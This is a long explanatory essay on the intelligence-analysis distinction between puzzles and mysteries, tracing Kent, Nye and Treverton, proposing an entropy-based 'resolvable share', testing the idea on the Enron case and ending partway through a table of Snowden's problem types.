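# Puzzles and mysteries in intelligence and risk warning

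## Warning intelligence and the origin of the distinction

Intelligence analysts interpret information about foreign threats for governments, and many sort the questions they face into puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle is a question that already has an answer, which the right information would reveal. A mystery is a question that no fact available now could settle, because the answer depends on future events and choices. Gregory Treverton, an American scholar and former intelligence official, made the two terms well known. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who chaired the US government's main body for intelligence estimates, made the same distinction at about the same time in slightly different words. A CIA essay from 1964 contains much of the idea but doesn't use the two terms.

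Two questions about Moscow show the difference. "How many warheads does a Soviet missile carry?" is the stock puzzle that Treverton, in *Intelligence for an Age of Terror* (2009), offers. Soviet engineers knew the number, and an American who recruited the right engineer would have known it too. The other question is one that Nye (1996), in *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, put to a commission reviewing the US intelligence agencies: would Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, still be in power a year later? Stealing would not help, Nye said, because Yeltsin did not know either. Russia was to hold a presidential election that summer, and nobody had voted yet. (Nye's own example of something a spy can steal was the size of the warhead on an SS-20, a Soviet medium-range missile.)

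### Collection, analysis and warning

The distinction is easiest to understand in light of how American intelligence divides its labour between collection and analysis. Collection means gathering information from spies, intercepts, satellites or open sources, which include anything published or freely observable. Analysis means interpreting that information. In the Cold War system that Treverton describes, each collecting agency had its own kind of source. The CIA ran spies, the National Security Agency intercepted signals, and a third agency handled imagery. The analysts worked in separate offices at the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department.

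Much of what analysts write is current intelligence, which is roughly the morning's news. Nye read it as an assistant secretary of defense, and told the commission that he sometimes struggled to find five minutes for a two-page summary. An estimate is slower and more ambitious. It is a formal judgement about something uncertain, often the future, and in a National Intelligence Estimate the agencies make that judgement jointly. According to Ford's *Estimative Intelligence*, they pool their data, describe the main forces at work, judge which trends look likely and what might divert them, and record who disagrees.

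Warning means telling a government that an attack or some other harm is coming while it can still act. Practitioners distinguish strategic warning, that a danger exists and is growing, from tactical warning of where and when it will strike. Two surprise attacks shaped how the United States organised both kinds. According to Treverton's *Reshaping National Intelligence for an Age of Information*, Washington concluded after Pearl Harbor that the critical pieces of warning had been in the system but that the separate army and navy intelligence organisations had never assembled them. It therefore created a central agency with access to everything. After North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the CIA acquired an Office of National Estimates. *Beacon and Warning*, a history of that office, says its job was to anticipate events as well as analyse them. That job went well beyond the Pearl Harbor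 lesson, which treated warning as a puzzle with all the pieces already available.

Analysts also borrow the terms signal and noise. A signal is information that bears on the coming event, and noise is the larger mass of information that does not. Warning is hard because the two look alike before the event. A post-mortem is an inquiry, held after a warning fails, into why nobody foresaw or prevented the disaster.

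India's nuclear tests of May 1998 illustrate all this. The director of central intelligence, George Tenet, asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out why the tests had surprised Washington. Jeremiah's report stayed secret, but he publicly briefed its conclusions, which Treverton's book discusses. The United States apparently had no useful spy in India. Only one imagery analyst at the national imagery agency worked full-time on the Indian programme, and the satellites took far more pictures than anyone could examine. American analysts had spotted test preparations in 1995 and 1996, and diplomats had used the evidence to talk India out of testing, but this also showed India what the satellites could see. India then kept the test site constantly ready, creating noise so that the real preparations would not stand out.

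According to Treverton, the clearest signal came from an unclassified source, a small newsletter circulating among Sikhs in British Columbia that reported feverish activity near the test site a few days before the explosion. The BJP, the Hindu nationalist party that had just taken office, had also said in its published programme that it would exercise the option of nuclear weapons, but American officials read that as campaign talk. Without hindsight, an analyst who came across the newsletter in the first week of May would have needed a reason to trust this hostile émigré sheet over the others, and over the Indian diplomats who were saying that no test was imminent.

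### Kent's three statements

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, directed the Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. His paper *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) first appeared in *Studies in Intelligence*, a CIA journal, and was classified Confidential. Most of the paper is about how to word odds, but it opens with a set of categories directly relevant to puzzles and mysteries.

Kent imagines a briefing officer pointing at a map and making three remarks about a foreign country, "the Blanks". The first is that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is knowable and known because it was photographed. The second is that it is almost certainly a military airfield. This is knowable, but the officer does not precisely know it. The aircraft are all military and the support area looks like that of other military fields, which Kent says takes the case about 90 percent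 of the way. The third is that the Blanks could easily lengthen the runways and bring the field into their system of strategic bases, and that possibly, or even probably, they will. This may be "something that no man alive can know", because the Blanks may not have made up their minds.

So Kent separated what is knowable but unknown to us from what nobody can know, thirty years before Nye and Treverton published. His distinction doesn't match theirs exactly, because his third kind of statement is one made almost without evidence, about a matter that may be unknowable but need not be. If the Blanks' general staff had already signed an order to extend the runway, the officer's remark would have just as little evidence behind it, but it would concern a puzzle.

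Kent saw this. His real example is a National Intelligence Estimate of March 1951, which called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". He writes that the judgement was of the second type or the third, depending on whether the Soviets had made a binding decision, but that in either case the estimators had to decide how likely an attack was and find words that conveyed it. For Kent, the distinction made very little difference to the analyst's job, which was to weigh the situation and state odds where the evidence allowed. *Beacon and Warning* portrays him as a believer in a science of prediction who thought even geopolitics was inherently knowable, which may partly explain why he did not develop the idea further.

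### Secrets, puzzles and mysteries

The vocabulary came out of the National Intelligence Council, which succeeded Kent's office. Nye became the council's chair in March 1993, and Treverton served as its vice chairman and managed the production of its estimates. Nye's *Peering into the future* appeared in the July–August 1994 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, and Treverton's "Estimating Beyond the Cold War" followed that autumn in the *Defense Intelligence Journal*. Publication dates a few months apart are almost no evidence of who first used the words in the office.

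Neither Nye nor Treverton claimed to have invented the distinction. Nye told the commission in 1996 that he and others had spoken before of the difference between mysteries and secrets. Treverton, in his foreword to Moore's *Sensemaking* (2011), a book on intelligence analysis, writes that "I and others" divided problems into puzzles and mysteries "or variants of those words", and cites the 1994 article as his own version.

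Treverton's "puzzle" is a more general term than Nye's "secret", because a puzzle needs only to have an answer, whereas a secret is something that somebody is hiding. The commission adopted Nye's pair of terms in its report. The first chapter, *The Need to Maintain an Intelligence Capability*, defines secrets as information "that is knowable but hidden" and repeats the question of whether a foreign leader will be in power in a year. It also classes what a foreign leader is thinking as a mystery, on the ground that nobody can know this unless the leader reveals it. By Nye's reasoning that is a mistake. Yeltsin did not know whether he would last the year, but he did know what he was thinking, and he might have told an aide who would repeat it. Within weeks of Nye's testimony, the meaning of "mystery" had begun to shift from "not yet decided" towards "very hard to find out".

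In October 2004, *Making Sense of Transnational Threats* (Fishbein and Treverton, 2004), a paper from the CIA's centre for the study of analysis, called puzzles and mysteries "familiar terminology in intelligence studies". Malcolm Gladwell introduced the terms to the general public in January 2007, when he used them in *The New Yorker* to reinterpret the collapse of the energy company Enron. In a passage that IFTF's *Puzzles, mysteries, post-normal science, and thinking about the future* reproduces, Gladwell credited Treverton and explained that Osama bin Laden's whereabouts were a puzzle, while what would happen in Iraq after Saddam Hussein fell had been a mystery. Accounting Today's *The 'Mystery' of Enron* noted the stir the article caused on tax, accounting and legal blogs. Treverton's own popular account, *Risks and Riddles*, appeared in Smithsonian later that year and discusses Gladwell's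 article. After this, accounts of the distinction mostly left out Nye, which is how it came to be attributed to Treverton although several people had drawn it.

### Why the end of the Cold War made the terms attractive

For forty years the most urgent questions in American intelligence were about the Soviet arsenal, such as how many missiles it held, where they were, how far they could fly and how accurate they were. The Soviet Union was a closed country and published almost none of this, so the agencies had, in the words of Treverton and O'Connell (1997), "a virtual monopoly" on the information. Missing information also usually kept its value from one day to the next, as Treverton points out in *Smithsonian*, and this made it reasonable to spend billions of dollars on satellites. *Seeking for Strategy* (Treverton 2018), a short history of the National Intelligence Council, describes the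 series of estimates on Soviet strategic nuclear forces as a virtually continuous enterprise, with one year's edition leading into the next. The estimates included projections, but analysts made them mostly by working out production rates, payloads and accuracy.

In his testimony, Nye described how intelligence work changed after the Soviet Union collapsed. Priorities no longer followed from the balance of power. The agencies cut back on Somalia as irrelevant, but soon needed to know about it because American forces were there. Technical projections also came to depend more on politics. An analyst could estimate that Iran would need about ten years to build a nuclear weapon using its own facilities. Once Soviet nuclear material and expertise might reach Iran through black markets, that estimate depended on what smugglers, officials and unpaid scientists would do. Nye concluded that a higher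 proportion of the questions policymakers wanted answered were now mysteries. Nobody seems to have measured this, but his impression is plausible, and he had both produced intelligence and used it.

In his 2009 book, Treverton drew a sharper contrast by comparing the Soviet Union with terrorist groups. The Soviet Union was a hierarchical, slow-moving state, and officials shared a rough story about how states behave. Terrorist groups vary in size and form, and new ones appear without notice, so officials have no such story to help them interpret a new report. Information about the Soviet Union was scarce and came mainly from secret sources, whereas there is too much information about terrorists, and a good deal of it is wrong.

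The last item in the comparison matters most. Treverton argues that, as a first approximation, the Soviet Union "would do what it would do", whatever Washington did. He quotes Harold Brown, the former defense secretary who also chaired Nye's commission, on the nuclear competition: "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build." Terrorists, by contrast, look for gaps in the defences and shape their plans to fit, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did with airline security. What they will do next depends partly on what the defender does next, which the defender has not yet decided. Fishbein and Treverton argue that a good forecast therefore becomes a "self-negating" prophecy, because it leads to new precautions and the group adapts to them. A question is a mystery if its answer depends on choices that nobody has made yet, not if a flood of unreliable reports merely makes it harder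 to answer.

The contrast is too neat as history, and Treverton partly concedes this, noting that there were mysteries during the Cold War as well. Kent's Yugoslav estimate may have dealt with one. Fishbein and Treverton also report that the workshops behind their paper seemed to be mainly comparing the Soviet Union with al-Qaeda. Some participants objected that crisis diplomacy between states can be as fluid as terrorist activity, and that some organised crime syndicates are as stable as countries. India was a friendly democratic state in 1998, yet it adapted its conduct to what American satellites could see. Puzzles also persisted, and in 2011 Treverton's example of a current one was whether al-Qaeda possessed fissile material, which is needed to make nuclear bombs.

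### The practical claim

Kent's distinction did not change what an analyst should do, but Nye and Treverton used theirs to recommend where money and effort should go. A puzzle, in Fishbein and Treverton's words, is "primarily a challenge to collection", so if the answer exists, the effort should go into obtaining it. No stolen document contains the answer to a mystery, so collection matters less and the effort should go into analysis. Treverton calls this work framing, which means identifying the factors that will decide the matter, how they interact and which outcomes are likely.

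Nye added that the material for such analysis is mostly public. He warned that agencies that pride themselves on stealing secrets may miss how much of the good work on mysteries draws on open sources. He compared them to people who have several very good jigsaw pieces but can't see the picture on the box, which journalists and academics could often supply. When pressed on the proportions, he suggested supposing that 80 percent of the solution to a mystery lay in open sources and 20 percent in clandestine ones. For North Korea the mix might be 90 percent clandestine, and for the environment or AIDS 90 percent open. He also wanted several agencies to analyse the same mystery separately. By his estimate, State Department analysts were more optimistic and the Pentagon's more pessimistic in about eight cases out of ten, with the CIA in between. He argued that the government could afford the duplication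 because analysis took less than a tenth of the intelligence budget.

These figures are guesses by a practitioner with an interest in the matter. Nye had run the estimating council, and in the same testimony he proposed renaming it and moving it from CIA headquarters to downtown Washington. The theory that important questions increasingly call for estimators is convenient for estimators. It may still be right, but its two claims are not equally strong. Collection alone cannot settle a mystery, by definition. The claim that mysteries call for open sources and puzzles for secret ones is a generalisation from the Soviet case, and Nye's own figure for North Korea fits it poorly.

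Analysts can also work on puzzles using open sources. The CIA's reconstruction of the Soviet economy in the 1950s was a huge puzzle, and it began with published Soviet sources. Analysts also took Soviet goods apart to work out what they would have cost in the West. Kent's first intelligence job was in a research branch of the wartime Office of Strategic Services, where about 900 scholars found that they could produce most of what the military needed from libraries, newspapers and radio reports. He spent his first day there at the Library of Congress, pulling journal articles on the Mediterranean.

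## What makes a question a puzzle or a mystery

The advice to spend on collection for puzzles and on analysis for mysteries is sensible only if somebody can tell the two apart. This is easy for questions about a missile already in its silo or an election that hasn't been held yet. Other questions are harder to classify because Treverton, Nye and the writers who adopted their terms use at least six different tests, which don't always give the same answer. The tests agree on the stock examples, so they are easy to mistake for a single test.

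### Six tests

In Smithsonian, Treverton distinguishes puzzles from mysteries mainly by whether an answer already exists, meaning that the events that determine it have happened.

Nye's test is whether somebody knows the answer, because then a spy could steal it. This is stricter than asking whether an answer exists, since nobody can know an answer that does not exist yet, but an answer can exist without anybody knowing it. Treverton's article contains a good example, though he uses it for another purpose. An oil field holds a definite quantity of oil. Drilling would help to determine that quantity, but no company or ministry has a file with the true figure for a spy to steal.

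Another test is whether more information would leave only one possible answer. Treverton writes that no evidence can settle a mystery definitively. No single person needs to have all the information. The pieces of Nye's jigsaw might be spread among a dozen people who have never met, none of whom knows what the picture is. But the test is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the information only has to exist or also has to be obtainable.

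A fourth test is how much information the analyst has. According to the *Smithsonian* article, a lack of information frustrates people who solve puzzles, whereas mysteries "often grow out of too much information".

In his 2009 book, Treverton also distinguishes mysteries from puzzles by subject matter, writing that mysteries are typically about "people, not things". Another criterion in the book is that a puzzle's answer does not depend on what the asker does. Treverton applies this criterion so broadly that he calls even the present capabilities of terrorists a mystery.

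He hedges two of these tests with "often" and "typically", and they work better as common signs of a puzzle or mystery than as definitions. The problem is that people then use these signs to classify questions.

### Four cases on which the tests conflict

The table applies each test to four questions. The first is where Osama bin Laden was hiding in 2007, the year Gladwell used this question as the model of a puzzle. The second is what Russian inflation will be next year. The third is whether a group that has planned an attack for a certain day will carry it out. The fourth, based on Kent's Yugoslav estimate, is whether Stalin had decided by March 1951 to attack, assuming he told nobody and left no record.

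| Test | Bin Laden's hiding place | Next year's inflation | The planned attack | Stalin's unrecorded decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer exists now | Puzzle | Mystery | Mystery | Puzzle |
| Somebody knows it | Puzzle | Mystery | Mystery | Mystery |
| More information would settle it | Puzzle | Mystery | Mystery | Puzzle in principle |
| Information is scarce | Puzzle | Mystery | Puzzle | Puzzle |
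| It concerns things, not people | Mystery | Mystery | Mystery | Mystery |
| It does not depend on the asker | Unclear | Mystery | Mystery | Puzzle |

Where bin Laden was hiding was a puzzle, even though the question concerned a person who would have moved if he had learned that the Americans were close. Gladwell, in a passage quoted in Kellblog's *Open Secrets* (2007), expected the key to come from someone close to bin Laden, and the CIA eventually followed his courier to a compound in Pakistan. American officials then gave widely differing odds that he was inside, but the question had a definite answer. A test that treats questions about things as puzzles and questions about people as mysteries therefore misclassifies its most famous case. It also wrongly makes the date of the next large earthquake a puzzle. Earthquakes involve no people and do not change in response to being studied, but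 no fact that a seismologist can collect today will give that date.

All six tests class a year's inflation as a mystery, but that result depends on when someone asks the question. In January, the answer depends on decisions that the central bank, the finance ministry and several million shopkeepers will make over the year. Stealing the central bank's forecast would not settle the question, because the bank doesn't know whether its forecast is right. By the middle of December, most of the year's prices are on record, and the same question is nearly a puzzle.

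Intelligence agencies are most likely to go wrong with planned attacks. The plan exists, its author knows it, and an informer could hand over a copy. Getting that copy would be a major success for collection, but it would establish only what the plan was on the day it was taken. It couldn't establish whether the attack will take place, because the author may lose his nerve, fall out with his bomb-maker or notice new guards at the gate. A general can withdraw even a signed order, like the one that Kent's Blanks might have issued for their longer runway.

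Stalin's decision shows that a question can be a puzzle by definition, because it has an answer, even when no one can get the information that would settle it. If he made up his mind and told no one, the answer became unrecoverable when he died in 1953. Historians can still argue about troop movements and Hungarian arms deliveries, but they can't establish what he decided. For anyone deciding where to spend money, the question is therefore like next year's inflation, since collecting more information won't answer either one.

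When the tests conflict, a question should be classified by whether an answer exists. Of the six tests, only this one explains why stealing information is pointless in Yeltsin's case, where nobody had voted yet. Asking whether anybody knows the answer is a good practical shortcut, since somebody usually does when a government is hiding something. The remaining tests are useful for describing how hard the work will be or how the asker fits into it.

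### Induction and deduction

Treverton also writes in the 2009 book that solving puzzles is inductive, while framing mysteries is deductive, because "the analysis begins where the evidence ends". The two words don't fit in their ordinary senses. The conclusion of a deductive argument must be true if its premises are. An inductive argument goes beyond its premises, for instance from past cases to the next one, so its conclusion can be false even when its premises are true.

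Puzzle-solving often involves a good deal of deduction. If a certain missile fits only in a silo of a certain width, and a photograph shows that every silo at a base is narrower, then the base has no such missiles in its silos. Crosswords, with which Treverton opens his *Smithsonian* article, also work largely by elimination. But his account of framing in the same article is inductive, because the analyst judges the critical factors by "some sense of how they have interacted in the past", and they may not interact that way again. His medical example also conflicts with the label, as it is a clear case of inductive reasoning. Doctors practising what he calls "Bayesian mystery framing" start from a probability of disease and revise it as inconclusive test results arrive.

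Read more charitably, Treverton's distinction reasonably describes two ways of working, bottom-up and top-down, but it still doesn't separate the two kinds of question. Someone solving a puzzle starts with reports and photographs and builds up to a conclusion, while someone framing a mystery starts with a theory, such as how authoritarian governments fall, and applies it to a particular country. But solving a puzzle also requires theory, since a photo interpreter needs a theory of what a missile site looks like before treating a smudge as evidence of one.

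The reasoning in Kent's airfield example, from the look of the field to its likely purpose, fits neither word. Philosophers call it abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, argues for a larger role for abduction in intelligence analysis, which he thinks earlier theorists wrongly reduced to the psychology of analysts. Abduction explains what somebody has already observed, so it suits puzzles well. It also helps with mysteries, because working out why a government behaved as it did last year is usually the first step towards judging what it will do next.

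### Measuring how much facts would settle

The question about the planned attack depends partly on facts that already exist and partly on choices that nobody has made yet. Most questions that reach an intelligence agency are like this, so it is more useful to measure how much of a puzzle each one is than to sort them into two categories. Information theory has a suitable measure, which statisticians call the uncertainty coefficient, though it has not been used in the debate over puzzles and mysteries. Here it is called the resolvable share, meaning the fraction of the uncertainty about a question that obtainable facts would remove.

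Let Y be the answer and O the facts that somebody could obtain. Then

resolvable share = 1 − H(Y|O) / H(Y)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Roughly, entropy is the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions that a person would need to ask to find out the answer. If the answer is certain, the entropy is zero. For a fair coin it is one, and information theorists call that amount one bit. For eight equally likely hiding places it is three bits, since each good question halves the list. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about half a bit, because most of the time there is little to find out. H(Y|O) is the entropy that remains, on average, once the obtainable facts are known.

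In an invented example, analysts put the chance that a government will test a nuclear weapon this year at 30 percent. They think it is as likely as not that the government has a device ready. The chance of a test is 55 percent if it does and 5 percent if it has to use a hastily assembled substitute. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall chance is the average, 30 percent. Whether a device is ready is a puzzle, because a spy in the right workshop could find the answer.

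For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). This is 0.88 bits before the spy reports, when p is 30 percent, and either 0.99 bits (at 55 percent) or 0.29 bits (at 5 percent) afterward. Since the spy is equally likely to report either way, the average uncertainty after the report is 0.64 bits. The resolvable share is 1 − 0.64/0.88, or about 27 percent, so nearly three quarters of the uncertainty would remain even after a perfect answer to the puzzle.

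Although the spy reduces the analysts' uncertainty on average, a report that a device is ready makes them less certain about the test than they were before. Their estimate rises from 30 percent to 55 percent, which is closer to an even chance. They have learned something important, but a director who paid for the spy expecting an answer may find it hard to accept that the question is now more open.

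Now suppose that the ruler may also have signed a secret order to test. When a device is ready, there is an even chance that the order exists, and a test follows 95 percent of the time with the order and 15 percent of the time without it. An agency that could learn both whether the device is ready and whether the order exists would remove about 58 percent of the original uncertainty. The question is the same as before, but the ruler has now made some of the relevant choices and left a trace of them. If he has yet to consider the matter, there is no order to find, and the share of uncertainty the agency could remove falls back to 27 percent. That share generally rises as the date approaches and people commit themselves.

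"Obtainable" has to mean obtainable by a particular agency, in a particular time and at a tolerable price. The resolvable share is zero for Stalin's unrecorded decision, as it is for next week's lottery numbers. An analyst still has to ask whether the answer exists, because the share alone does not distinguish an answer that can't be obtained from one that doesn't exist yet. The share also depends on the probabilities used to calculate it, and many people doubt that anyone can give sensible probabilities for a mystery. It does not measure the value of the information either. Removing a twentieth of the uncertainty about a nuclear attack could be worth more than removing all of it about a trade ministry's negotiating position.

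Nye's model example of a mystery also contains a puzzle. In January 1996, whether Yeltsin would be in power a year later depended on an election and on his heart, which had put him in hospital twice in 1995. His heart's condition was partly a puzzle, because his doctors had information about it that he had good reason to hide from voters and that a spy could have stolen. He won the election, had a bypass operation in November and was still president the following January. Treverton's medical example also combines the two. Whether a patient has a tumour today is a puzzle, even if the scan is imperfect, but whether high blood pressure will lead to heart disease in ten years is a mystery, because it depends partly on what the patient does about it. Similarly, how much oil is in the ground is a puzzle, but how much of it a company will pump out is a mystery, because that depends on future prices.

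### Whether determinism turns every mystery into a puzzle

A philosopher may object that the distinction between puzzles and mysteries relies on an open future. If the world is deterministic, its present state and the laws of nature together fix everything that follows, so the result of the Russian election was already fixed when Nye testified. There would be no mysteries for the intellect Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined, which knew the position of every particle and could calculate the rest of history.

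The objection is partly right. If determinism is true, the statement that a mystery has no answer yet can be true only as a claim about the facts a person could collect. In January 1996 no document, conversation or photograph could have revealed the result. If the result was fixed, it was fixed by the combined state of a hundred million voters and everything that would act on them by the summer, which no agency can collect. Small errors in such a description would also grow until the forecast was worthless. The resolvable share is unaffected because O contains only obtainable facts, which excludes Laplace's inventory of particles.

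The objection still shows that the line between puzzles and mysteries can move. Tomorrow's weather depends on events that have not happened yet, but satellites and computers have removed much of the uncertainty that forecasters faced a few generations ago. Forecasters now collect more facts and also learn more from each one, since a better theory lowers H(Y|O) even when O stays the same. A question may therefore look like a mystery only because nobody has yet understood the information already available. Gladwell and his critics argued about this possibility in the case of Enron.

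### Enron as a test case

Enron was a Houston energy company that grew out of a gas pipeline business and became famous for trading energy as a commodity. Kroger (2005), a former prosecutor in the Enron case, records in *Enron, Fraud, and Securities Reform* that *Fortune* named it America's most innovative company five years running. At its peak, its shares sold for 55 times annual earnings, about four times the ratio for comparable firms. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its shares had fallen from $84 to pennies within the year, and investors had lost about $61 billion.

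The prosecutors treated the Enron case as a puzzle in which executives had hidden the missing information. Gladwell argued in January 2007 that it was closer to a mystery. Enron had set up about 3,000 special-purpose entities, separate companies each created for a particular deal, which could borrow without the debt appearing on Enron's balance sheet. Investors complained that Enron had told them too little about these entities. But Gladwell wrote that the paperwork for each one probably ran to more than a thousand pages, and that publishing all three million pages "scarcely would have helped" (quoted in Talking Biz News, *Nocera has a problem with Gladwell's Enron story*, 2007). By his account, enough information was already public for a reader to see that the company was in trouble, but hardly anybody had read it.

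His best evidence was a project by six students at Cornell's business school, who analysed Enron from its published accounts for a course in the spring of 1998. They found signs that the company might be manipulating its earnings, and recommended selling the shares. Anyone could then have read their report on the school's website.

Others also learned a lot from public documents. Sherman, in *Enron*, describes the investor James Chanos going through the company's filings and marking the dubious footnotes. In November 2000 Chanos bet on a fall in the share price, and the following February he tipped off Bethany McLean, a reporter at *Fortune*. When McLean asked Wall Street analysts how Enron made its money, she got a lot of shrugs, according to Marketplace's *Looking back at Enron's collapse, 25 years later* (2026). Kroger, who has no sympathy for the defence, adds that the Securities and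 Exchange Commission did not review Enron's quarterly statements and that most analysts repeated what management told them.

Joe Nocera, a business columnist at *The New York Times*, replied within days. He wrote that many struggling companies have dwindling cash flow and a poor return on capital, but few of them are frauds. The charge against Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, was "hiding things out of sight that would have exposed the fraud". Nocera's main example was the broadband business, which reported tens of millions of dollars in revenue but never generated much cash. The script for one conference call with investors included remarks about the division's troubles, but Skilling left them out. Investors could not have discovered this by reading the filings more closely.

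There may also have been pure secrets. Econlib (2009) reproduces an account of the Global Galactic agreement, which purportedly listed illegal side deals between the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, and the chief accountant, guaranteeing that Fastow would not lose money on certain entities he managed. If the document was genuine, a few people knew of promises that meant supposedly independent deals were not independent, and a spy in the right office could have copied the document.

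Gladwell and Nocera are partly answering different questions. McLean's headline was "Is Enron Overpriced?", and the filings went a long way toward answering that. Chanos needed only to be confident that the shares cost too much. It is harder to tell from the same filings whether the executives were lying. Daniel Beneish, an accounting professor at Indiana University, devised a formula called the M-Score that looks for signs of manipulation in a company's accounts. The Kelley School of Business quotes him as saying that it detected Enron before the collapse, when he was consulting for Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. That appears to support Gladwell, but the school also illustrates how many false alarms later models of this type produce. Among 10,000 listed companies, about 60 of them fraudulent, they catch 42 of the frauds and wrongly flag 3,976 honest firms. A flag therefore raises the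 chance that a company is fraudulent from 0.6 percent to about 1 percent. On these numbers, knowing whether a company was flagged removes only about 3 percent of the uncertainty about whether it is a fraud, even though the question is a puzzle that the executives could answer.

The claim that investors had too much information also needs qualifying. Knowledge at Wharton explained that accounting rules required a parent company to report a subsidiary's full balance sheet only if it owned more than half of the subsidiary. Shareholders had never received a proper report on the entities that Enron controlled. In April 2001 a hedge fund manager complained to Skilling on a conference call that Enron was the only financial institution that could not produce a balance sheet or cash flow statement, both fairly short documents, with its earnings. Lewis (2026) recounts in *Jeffrey Skilling* that Skilling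 thanked him and called him an asshole.

### Treverton's retelling and Skilling's sentence

Treverton took a position between the two sides of the dispute in *Smithsonian* later in 2007. In his account, a few financial analysts had treated Enron as a mystery a year before the scandal, because its profits depended on events that had not yet occurred. The company had counted expected gains from its deals before any money came in, and it had almost no cash flow. When the gains failed to materialise, the company collapsed. "At that point, Enron became a puzzle", he writes, and the prosecutors solved it.

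The first half of this is a better argument than Gladwell's. Whether a long energy contract will make a profit depends on future prices, so the accounts did contain a mystery, and it had nothing to do with the number of pages. But the collapse did not turn the mystery into a puzzle. Whether Skilling was deceiving investors was already a puzzle in 2000, and the bankruptcy only gave investigators the power to open the files. No file contained the date of the collapse. The Cornell students were right about the accounts in 1998, but anyone who followed their advice then saw the shares rise from roughly $30 early that year to over $80 in January 2001, according to figures in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Jeffrey K. Skilling*. How long other investors would keep believing in Enron depended on what those investors did next.

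Treverton ends with Skilling's 24-year sentence, which is now out of date. A jury convicted Skilling in May 2006 of conspiracy, insider trading, 12 counts of securities fraud and five of making false statements to auditors. In January 2009 an appeals court upheld the convictions but threw out the sentence. The trial judge had increased it because he counted Enron's pension plan as a "financial institution" that Skilling had endangered, which the appeals court ruled was an error. Fortune's *Enron the real story behind Jeff Skilling's big sentence reduction* (2013) reports that Skilling went to the Supreme Court twice without getting the conviction overturned. In June 2013 the judge imposed a new sentence of 14 years under an agreement in which Skilling gave up all further appeals and about $42 million went to victims. He left custody in February 2019 after 12 years in prison and six months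 in a halfway house, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Enron CEO Jeffrey Skilling released from federal custody* (2019).

None of this does much to support Gladwell's argument. Skilling's shorter sentence came from a dispute over the sentencing rules and from a bargain, and no court found that Enron had told investors enough. The convictions for lying to auditors weaken Gladwell's argument, because auditors saw far more than the public did and still did not get the truth. The case against Skilling does have one real flaw. After the trial, his lawyers discovered notes that prosecutors had not given them, in which Fastow had said he didn't think he had told Skilling about the Global Galactic agreement. At the trial, Fastow had testified that he did tell him. The appeals court called the failure to disclose the notes "troubling" but left the verdict in place. What Skilling knew about that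 agreement is a puzzle, and people still disagree about the answer after a trial, an appeal and the release of several million documents.

### Whether too much information makes a mystery

One way to test Gladwell's idea is to imagine a reader with unlimited time and a perfect understanding of accounting. If that reader could answer the question from the pages already available, it is a hard puzzle. If the decisive page is missing, the question is still a puzzle, but somebody has to find the page. It is a mystery only if the reader would still have to wait for events after reading all three million pages. Enron raised all three kinds of question, and the number of pages doesn't determine which kind a question is.

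No such reader exists in practice, which gives Gladwell's point some force. Schwarcz argues in *Rethinking the Disclosure Paradigm in a World of Complexity* that some deals are so complicated that a company must either oversimplify them or describe them in a way most professional investors can't understand. For those investors, the resolvable share is low even though every fact is on file. Better readers can raise that share, and better tools might too. *Disclosure 2.0*, an article in the *Tulane Law Review*, considers whether new technology could help investors understand complex firms without overtaxing them. Such technology still could not have shown an investor in 2000 what natural gas would cost in 2010.

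Mysteries often come with too much information, but puzzles can too. When the answer depends on what many people will do, almost anything might matter, so analysts can discard little in advance. An intelligence agency looking for one truck in a million satellite photographs also has too much information, but its question is a puzzle because the truck has a definite location. The agency needs more people to look at the photographs or a faster way to sort them. If it treats the question as a mystery and commissions an essay on the critical factors instead, it will probably miss the truck.

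## Complexities: questions whose possible outcomes cannot be listed

In 2003 the CIA's Global Futures Partnership and the research organisation RAND held a series of one-day workshops on terrorism, weapons proliferation and organised crime. Intelligence analysts met more than 30 outsiders, including psychologists, historians and journalists. Participants kept asking whether these threats were puzzles or mysteries. Fishbein and Treverton, who wrote up the results, said neither word fitted well and proposed a third category, which they called complexities "for want of a better term".

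### Why neither category fitted

Some participants thought of terrorism as a puzzle with many of the key pieces missing. One objection is that much of what a warning analyst wants to know about a terrorist group doesn't exist yet, because its members haven't chosen a target or will change their minds. Fishbein and Treverton doubted that it helps to call something a puzzle if nobody can solve it, but this objection is weaker because Stalin's unrecorded decision is a puzzle that nobody can solve.

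Framing a question as a mystery assumes that an analyst can say well in advance which outcomes are most likely. Fishbein and Treverton thought analysts could do this for the broad direction of al-Qaeda or a crime syndicate, much as they could for a country. They didn't think analysts could do it for the tactics of a particular cell, or for loose jihadist networks that nobody had properly described, and they suspected that the most important warning problems were of this second kind.

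A complexity is a question with so many interacting actors that analysts cannot list even its possible outcomes in advance. Fishbein and Treverton give three features, which may occur in any combination: many small actors, fluid rules, and behaviour that depends more on the immediate situation than on the actor's settled characteristics. An analyst who has studied an army's exercises knows something about how it would fight its next war, because the army has a doctrine and a chain of command, which a cell of five people may lack. An intelligence target also adapts to whoever is watching it.

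A list of possible outcomes can be very long and still be complete. If ten groups each choose among five targets and four methods, there are about ten trillion combinations, which a computer could in principle print. The list fails when one group thinks of a fifth method, splits in two, or copies what another group did last week. Small disturbances can also grow, as in 1997, when a fairly minor crisis in the Thai currency spread across much of Asia.

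### Snowden's four kinds of problem

Fishbein and Treverton borrowed their framework from the management scientist David Snowden. Snowden's *Complex Acts of Knowing* (2002), on how organisations manage knowledge, draws on the theory of complex adaptive systems and divides problems into four kinds by how causes relate to effects. Kurtz and Snowden (2003) developed the scheme further, and Psych Safety's *The New Dynamics of Strategy*, a summary of their paper, gives the recommended response to each kind.

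| Kind | Causes and effects | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Each cause has one fixed effect | An engineering fault with a standard repair | Categorise it and apply the accepted practice |
| Knowable | A limited set of causes, with effects that depend on circumstances | Investing in a familiar line of business | Analyse it, with expert help |
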